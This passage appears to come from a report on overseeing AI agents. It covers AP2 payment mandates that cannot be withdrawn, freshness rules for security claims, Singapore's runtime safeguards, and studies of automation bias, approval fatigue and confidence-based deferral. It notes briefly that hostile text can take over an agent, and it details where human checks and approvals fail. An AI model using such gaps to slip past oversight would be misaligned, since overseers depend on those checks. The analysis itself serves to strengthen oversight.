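If the shopper is present, they sign the closed mandates directly, on a screen that no language model controls. A shopper who will be away instead signs open mandates, which set limits and include the agent's public key. The agent later signs the closed mandates with its own key, and the shop and the payment companies check them against those limits.

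If the shopper signs at $180 and the shop then issues a new checkout at $230, the digest no longer matches. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the shop has to compare the mandate with the latest checkout and return a signed error if they differ. If the shop doesn't issue a new checkout, its own signature commits it to $180.

If an open mandate allows up to $200, a price rise from $180 to $195 doesn't stop the purchase. The agent gets a new checkout, signs new closed mandates and pays without asking the shopper. If the price rises to $230, the wallet has to refuse the payment. The shop might not notice that the price is over the limit, because AP2 defines an amount limit only for payment mandates.

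The error code determines what happens after the refusal. One code means the mandate doesn't approve the action, and it ends the attempt. Another means the wallet couldn't confirm that the purchase meets the limits, and it allows the shop or wallet to bring the shopper back to approve the final price. The definitions allow either code when the price is too high, so one wallet could end the attempt to buy the lamp while another could let the shopper approve the higher price.

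An expiry time is optional in every mandate. For open mandates, AP2 recommends the shortest time in which the agent can finish the task, and the example mandates in its documentation last one hour. That would be too short for another example in the documentation, in which the shopper wants to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100, because the price drop might take weeks.

AP2 has no message for withdrawing a mandate. The documentation recommends that the shopping agent give users a way to manage their active mandates, but the specification doesn't cover managing them on other screens. If the shopper cancels in the agent's app, the app can stop signing purchases. But the shop and the wallet receive no notice of the cancellation, so they would still accept a purchase the agent had signed.

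This is a weak point because AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker, on the grounds that nobody can reliably prevent malicious text from taking over a language model. Under the current rules, the safest place to enforce a cancellation is the ordinary code that guards the agent's signing key. A stronger solution would let the wallet check whether the shopper has withdrawn the mandate.

### A freshness rule for every claim

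A proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, would make such omissions easier to find. *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols* (Bu, July 2026) asks designers of agent protocols to list each security claim separately. For each claim, they should specify who verifies it, what it applies to, a freshness rule such as an expiry time or revocation check, and what should happen if the claim is missing, outdated or impossible to verify.

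Applied to AP2, part of such a list could look like this:

| Claim | Freshness rule | Failure behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The shopper authorised the purchase | Expiry time, if the mandate has one | The shop or payment company returns a signed error |
| The checkout is the one in the mandate | The digest matches the latest checkout | The shop returns a signed error |
| The shopper hasn't withdrawn the mandate | None | None |

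When a receiver can't verify a claim, Bu permits the receiver to reject the action, reduce what the agent is allowed to do, quarantine the request, wait for a new authorisation, or go ahead and record a warning. The receiver should not silently accept the claim by default. Designers should also test their protocol with a delegation that has the right form but has expired or been revoked.

The draft sets no minimum standard for the rules themselves. A protocol could properly fill in the freshness column whether its mandates last ten minutes or ten years, though a reviewer would at least see the duration. The draft is one author's informational proposal, and it expires on 5 January 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

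### Singapore's framework for agents in finance

On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework for checking agents while they run. According to Fintech News Singapore, MAS developed SAFR with financial institutions and technology companies for agents that act on their own, for example by initiating payments or submitting trading orders.

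Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) describes safeguards in three parts, covering what the agent may do, how the institution assesses a proposed action just before execution, and which records it keeps in case the outcome differs from what it intended. WongPartnership's *MAS publishes industry white paper on safeguards for AI agents* adds that SAFR addresses when human oversight should begin. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* reports the premise behind the safeguards, which is that agents increasingly act too fast for people to intervene in practice.

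A check just before execution is much more recent than an approval given when the bank set up the agent, but it can still go out of date if the action is delayed. A trading order that passes the check at 10:00 and reaches the market at 10:20 could trade at a price outside what the check covered. The bank would need to attach an expiry time or a price limit to the order, or repeat the check when it sends the order.

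SAFR is not regulatory guidance, and MAS doesn't present it as what its supervisors will expect of banks. Banks' practice may also lag behind it. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a letter to The Business Times, a technology officer at the database company MongoDB recalls asking a senior banker whether a bank could adjust an agent's permissions immediately when circumstances change. The banker found the question difficult and thought it needed more analysis. This is weak evidence because it is a single conversation, reported by someone whose company sells software to banks.

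The letter also cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent. That expense gives a bank a reason to approve actions in batches or for long periods, which makes outdated approvals more likely.

### Short lifetimes and lost connections

A short lifetime limits how long a withdrawn approval stays usable, but makes the agent depend more on the approval service. Suppose agents renew each approval only when it expires, renewals are spread evenly over time, and nobody sends notices of withdrawal. Suppose the approval service then fails for ten minutes.

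| | 60-minute approvals | 5-minute approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals per agent per hour | 1 | 12 |
| Average time a withdrawn approval stays usable | 30 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Agents that lose their approval during the failure | 1 in 6 | All |

Early renewal solves the problem for the longer approvals. If agents renew them after 45 minutes, every agent has at least 15 minutes left when the service fails, and none loses its approval. Early renewal can't keep the 5-minute approvals from expiring, because the failure lasts more than 5 minutes.

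Checks at the moment of action have no such reserve. If a purchase needs answers from three services, each available 99.9% of the time, and they fail independently, about three purchases in 1,000 fail. Replies can also get lost. Under AP2, an agent that has presented an open mandate must not present another until it has received a signed rejection. If the connection drops before the receipt arrives, the agent can't safely try again, even if the shop never received the order. This rule prevents a double payment, but the shopper may not get the lamp.

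When the shop can't reach the approval service, it has to decide whether to go ahead or wait. If acting on a withdrawn approval costs 400 and a delay costs 5, the shop should go ahead only if fewer than 1.25% of approvals are withdrawn before use. That calculation fails if someone has cut the connection on purpose. A thief with a withdrawn mandate would benefit from a shop that accepts every mandate whenever the service is down, so the shop should at least delay large payments and payments from new customers until it can reach the service again.

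### Still authorised and still correct

An approval can remain valid after the purchase stops making sense. Suppose the lamp still costs $180 at 14:12, but the shopper's partner bought a lamp elsewhere at 14:05. The agent is still authorised to buy the lamp because the approval hasn't expired, the offer is still version 7, and the shopper, who hasn't heard about the other lamp, hasn't withdrawn the approval.

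A purchase can also be correct but no longer authorised. If the agent reaches the shop at 14:16, a minute after the approval expired, it has to ask again, even if nothing else has changed and it is highly confident.

| Mechanism | What it establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry time | The approval is within its period | Any change before the period ends |
| Lease with a token | This agent is still in charge of the task | New facts about the task |
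| Version check | The checked data hasn't changed | Facts without a version number |
| Revocation | No notice of withdrawal has arrived | A lost notice, or a reason to withdraw that the shopper doesn't know |

Only the version check tests a fact behind the decision. Santos-Grueiro includes such facts among the conditions of an approval, but his guarantee doesn't cover facts that the policy leaves out. The time limit by Shraga and colleagues estimates how long an approval will stay correct. That estimate requires a measurable quantity with a known limit, such as an account balance, but no such quantity shows whether a household still needs a lamp.

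The agent could reconsider the whole decision just before paying. That would catch more changes, but the model takes time to answer, and the facts could change again while it does. It would be quicker for the model to list the facts its decision depends on and for an ordinary program to recheck them at the time of payment. Merimi and colleagues found that lists made at the time of the decision helped to identify the news that mattered later. For the lamp, the list would have to include "nobody in the household has bought one". The shop can't check that, so the shopper's own agent would have to look at the partner's orders or ask.

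## How people respond to an agent's confidence

Asking a person about a doubtful decision helps only if the person decides better than the agent would have alone. Researchers measure three outcomes. Trust is how far the person believes the agent. Appropriate reliance means accepting the agent's correct outputs and rejecting its wrong ones. Team accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct after the person has accepted or changed what the agent proposed.

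One of these outcomes can rise while another falls. Suppose an agent sorts 100 complaints into 20 categories and gets 80 right. A supervisor who accepts everything also gets 80 right. Once she sees the agent's confidence, she rejects 20 of its choices, 12 of them wrong and 8 right. She trusts the agent less and now catches 12 of its 20 errors, but she has to sort the 20 rejected complaints herself. If she gets 15 of them right, the total rises to 87. If she gets only 5 right, it falls to 77, which is lower than if she had ignored the agent's confidence.

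### What a model knows and what its readers think it knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well a model's text alone conveys its confidence to readers. They gave 122 people a language model's answers to exam or trivia questions, each with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They calculated the model's confidence from its token probabilities.

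| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of the readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models could separate their right answers from their wrong ones fairly well, but their readers did only a little better than chance. The readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

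In a second experiment, another 179 people saw explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers were more confident when the wording expressed more certainty. The length of the explanation also affected their confidence, but longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is A".

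Each question appeared with all three wordings, whatever the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence. Calibration and discrimination improved in this subset, but participants' own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

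These models are now several generations old, so the size of the gap may have changed. Even with a newer model, readers would still be limited by not having a better answer themselves.

### Learning to correct a number

People can learn to correct for an AI's miscalibrated confidence if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 people over 50 rounds each. Every round, participants watched coloured dots for a second, saw which colour an AI had picked as more common and how confident it was, judged whether the AI was right, and then learned the outcome. The colours were equally common, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue.

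| How the AI reported confidence | Correct judgments, first 10 rounds | Correct judgments, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

By the end, the participants with the overconfident AI did as well as those with the standard one. They accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but only 19% in the last rounds. The reversed signal was much harder to learn. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of that group still judged no more than 60% of cases correctly, compared with under 15% of each of the other groups.

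Li and Steyvers model this learning with the log odds of a probability, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p):

log odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log odds of stated confidence

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is their sensitivity to its confidence. The formula works much like Platt scaling, except that the person adjusts b and w after every outcome, making larger adjustments when the outcome is more surprising. The average starting values were b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. A person with those values reads a stated 50% as about 65%, and a stated 10% as about 29%.

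Learning was unusually easy in the experiment because feedback was immediate and the confidence figures separated right from wrong so well that an ideal observer would have scored 97%. By contrast, a shop may discover a wrong refund weeks later or never. Practice also can't make up for confidence figures that separate right from wrong poorly, like those of the coding agents that estimated their own success.

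### Showing which part of an answer is doubtful

A long answer can contain both well-known facts and guesses, and a single confidence score doesn't show which is which. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared AI responses, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. Each of the other groups saw either one score for the whole response, a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on the doubtful words.

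The shading made people agree with the AI more often, possibly because most words in any fluent answer are easy to predict, so even a wrong answer looks mostly certain. The two kinds of score didn't increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw scores for each step also did fewer web searches and opened fewer of the links provided. They seem to have treated the scores as a substitute for checking. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

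The shading came from token probabilities, while the model generated the other scores as text. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more detail from the effects of a different measure or screen design. Villavicencio and colleagues defend the choice, arguing that each level of detail needs its own method in practice.

How an agent words its uncertainty also matters. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is uncertainty, but..." did.

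### Using confidence to decide who judges

Team accuracy improved when a program used an AI's confidence to decide whether the AI or people should judge each case. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, used 1,918 sentences from an AI model's answers, each labelled accurate or inaccurate by expert raters. An AI checker researched every sentence on the web and sampled its verdict 50 times. Its confidence was the share of valid samples that agreed with the most common verdict, and this was fairly well calibrated. If the confidence was 0.62 or lower, people judged the sentence instead.

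| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| The AI alone | 87.7% |
| The AI, with people judging the 280 least certain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The gain in accuracy from handing cases to people is the share handed over, multiplied by the difference between people's accuracy and the AI's on those cases. Here the share was 14.6%, or 280 sentences. People were right on 71.3% of them and the AI on 60.5%, so the gain was 1.6 percentage points.

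Both improvements may be somewhat overstated. Jain and colleagues chose the cutoff of 0.62 because it performed among the best on the same sentences. The people who saw the evidence also took part later, and some of them had already practised. In a later round, people who had practised but received no help raised the combined accuracy to 90.3%, so practice may explain part of the last increase in the table.

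Jain and colleagues also varied what people saw while they judged the least certain sentences. Without help, individuals were right 71.3% of the time when the AI's verdict was right and 61.5% when it was wrong. When they saw only the AI's search results and quotations from its sources, they scored 79.3% and 64.0%. This evidence therefore helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, since the difference between 61.5% and 64.0% was well within chance. Adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence raised accuracy to 84% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than those without help when it was wrong.

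People who saw only the verdict and the confidence also relied on the AI too much, even though the confidence was accurate and never above 62%. That was a correct warning about every one of these sentences, but it didn't protect people from the AI's errors. The experiment doesn't show that displaying the confidence caused the harm, because people who saw the verdict alone also did slightly worse on those errors.

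Practice did not make the displays more useful either. In the later round, the evidence no longer helped, and the full display lowered accuracy. An agent's designer would therefore need to repeat this kind of test as reviewers gain experience.

### When the reviewer is no better

Deferral worked in that study because different sentences were difficult for people and for the AI. On the 280 sentences, the AI's accuracy fell by 27 points from its overall level, but people's fell by only 9. If both had dropped to 60.5%, a perfectly calibrated signal would still have sent the right cases to people, but they would have been no more accurate than the AI on those cases. Accuracy would have stayed at 87.7% despite the money the company spent on reviews.

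The right review threshold therefore depends on the reviewer's error rate on the deferred cases. For these sentences, that rate was 29%, compared with 19% overall. A shop that tests its supervisors on ordinary refunds will overestimate how much they help with the difficult ones.

A reviewer may also lack independent information. If the shop's supervisor sees only the agent's account summary, she can check whether the conclusion follows from the summary but not whether the summary is accurate. To check that, she would need to see the original payment records or call the customer.

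Relying too little on an AI can also reduce accuracy. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37% of the questions correctly by themselves and 50% after seeing an AI's prediction. They knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so most of them would probably have done better by copying it. When explanations were added, accuracy was 49%, although the participants were more confident. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 systematic review that found under-reliance more common than over-reliance. A display that only makes people more suspicious of an AI could therefore reduce accuracy in many settings.

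### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

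| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, correct suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The table doesn't show the overall effect of the suggestions, because it has no figures for radiologists working without them. If radiologists did as well without suggestions as with correct ones, and a real system was wrong in 5% of cases, the most experienced group would lose about 2 percentage points of accuracy over all cases and the least experienced about 3. Correct suggestions in the other 95% would have to make up at least that loss for the system to be worth using.

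*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice increased the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, while wrong advice made decisions less accurate than no advice. The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, since a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less. If a clinician is right half the time without help, ten times the odds means being right about 91% of the time.

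The same review reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. This is a problem for agents because the cases they send to a person are often hard to verify. An agent can make verification easier by supplying the evidence with its question, which is consistent with the DeepMind study's result on quotations.

### Too many requests

A person who has to approve every action soon stops reading the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents that work on users' files. In 105 of them, the user's review was part of the problem. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't show what the action would do (some reports belong to both groups). For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Because the paper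 analyses only reports of trouble, it doesn't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

Users choose automatic approval partly because one session can produce hundreds of approval prompts. Reading 300 prompts properly, at 10 seconds each, would take 50 minutes. If three of the 300 actions are harmful, the user has to approve 99 harmless actions for each one they should reject.

Users accept 93% of the permission prompts from the coding agent Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic mentions the figure in a discussion of approval fatigue, but by itself it is weak evidence of fatigue, because a perfectly attentive user would also accept 93% of prompts if 93% of the proposed actions were fine. Measuring fatigue would require knowing what share of harmful actions users accept and whether that share rises with the number of prompts.

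*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed code from AI agents in public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of the reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approvals of code written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

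Yu and colleagues consider fading attention the most likely explanation, mainly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would produce the same pattern, since reviewers would find less to comment on, and all four main agents received updates during the period. The median time from submission to review also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which suggests longer queues. Without a measure of code quality, the study can't distinguish fading attention from better code.

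Calibrated confidence could reduce fatigue by cutting the number of requests. An agent that asks only about the 15 of its 300 actions it is least confident in leaves the user time to look at each one properly. But if its confidence is no lower for harmful actions than for safe ones, a harmful action is no more likely than any other to be among the 15, and the user no longer sees the other 285.

### How often deployed agents stop to ask

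Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most detailed figures on agents in use, covering Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Anthropic classified the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 user interruptions and 500,000 completed agent turns.

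| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To add missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get credentials or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
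| To get approval for an action | 11% | The requirements had changed | 5% |

Most of these stops are requests for something only the user can supply, such as a preference, a password or a missing detail. Users most often interrupt because the agent is missing context or has made a mistake, which shows that it also sometimes carries on when it should have asked.

Anthropic takes the higher rate of questions on complex tasks as a sign that the agent is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty, though it adds that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. But an agent that asked at random once every ten minutes would also ask more often on long tasks. A better test would compare how often the task succeeds with and without the question. Claude itself did the classification, and nearly all the sessions involved programming, where a user can run the result to check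 it.

Experienced users let Claude Code act without approval more often, but they also interrupted it more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approvals about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. The share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced ones. Anthropic concludes that experienced users watch the work and step in when necessary. They may also have given the agent harder tasks, which would need more corrections however closely they watched. A user who relies on interrupting has to notice a problem before the action takes effect. That works for an edit to a file under version control, but not for a refund that goes out in a second.

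In 2019, Google's Duplex was booking restaurant tables by phone. Google told The New York Times that human callers started about a quarter of the calls and that people had to step in on 15% of the rest, according to Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*. The software therefore completed about 64% of the calls without human help.

### Human callers behind Meta's Muse

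Meta tested a similar arrangement in 2026 with Muse, its personal agent, which can phone American businesses to book appointments, check stock or get quotes. Shivam relays a Reuters report, based on internal Meta posts, that Meta switched on a "human concierge" for half of its employees. When Muse can't complete a call, it hands the task to a trained contractor, who makes the call and finishes the job.

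In one case, an insurance company kept hanging up on Muse, an AI agent, because it recognised that an AI was calling. Muse could have been completely certain about the customer's request and still have failed. An agent that reports only how confident it is that it understood the request, and not how likely the other side is to talk to it, can hand over too late.

A Meta vice-president wrote in a post that human callers succeeded 95% to 98% of the time and that the AI alone succeeded less often. The post didn't come with a published evaluation, and the two groups of calls may differ in difficulty. Employees worried that contractors would see private information, and one wrote that the company was "one bug away" from leaking unnecessary details to them. Meta said it would release the feature only when it was ready and with proper disclosures.

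Suppose an agent has to cancel a home insurance policy before it renews at 17:00, and the insurer has hung up on the agent twice. At 15:40 the agent hands the task to a human caller.

| What the caller needs | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Cancel the policy, and don't accept a new offer | The caller agrees to a cheaper renewal |
| Steps taken | Calls at 15:10 and 15:25, and a cancellation email at 15:30 | The caller doesn't ask whether the email arrived |
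| Reason for stopping | The insurer refuses automated callers | The caller looks for a problem with the policy |
| Open commitments | The agent promised the customer a written confirmation today | Nobody asks the insurer for one |
| Time left | 80 minutes until the renewal | The task waits in a queue until tomorrow |

TechTarget's *Autonomous service still needs a human handoff* gives a similar list for customer service: the transcript, account history, completed actions, reason for escalation, suggested next steps and any risk or policy flags. The list has no separate entries for promises or deadlines. A colleague could find both in the transcript, but a driver who must take over a car in a few seconds, or a caller with a customer already on the line, wouldn't have time to search one.

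A list can include too much. The insurance caller needs the policy number and proof of authority to cancel, but not the customer's mailbox or bank details, which a full transcript might contain. People in the DeepMind study readily followed a wrong verdict, so suggested next steps also carry a risk. It seems safer to give the facts and their sources before the agent's suggestion.

### What the law and the standards require

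Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act cover information for the people who use and oversee high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. A shop's refund agent would normally not be high-risk. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts.

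Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's expected accuracy, how the provider measured it and which foreseeable circumstances could change it. They must also help users interpret the output. Article 14 requires a design that lets overseers understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, override an output and stop the system safely. It also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it.

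Neither article requires a confidence value for each output. A provider can meet the accuracy requirement in Article 13 by reporting one average for the whole system. Like the flat sender's constant 0.80, that average doesn't help an overseer judge whether a particular output is right. Awareness of automation bias may also do little by itself. Jain and colleagues warned their participants in several places that the AI's information could be misleading, and many still followed its wrong verdicts.

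ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification from 2024, deals with the controllability of automated AI systems. Its scope covers observing a system's state, transferring control, the cost of that transfer, and reacting to uncertainty during it. The scope doesn't mention a calibrated confidence value.

IEEE 7001, which IEEE (2022) lists as active, sets measurable, testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems so that assessors can determine how far a system complies. The standard's abstract doesn't mention confidence or calibration. Transparency and calibration are separate properties, since an agent could explain each of its decisions in full and still be overconfident.
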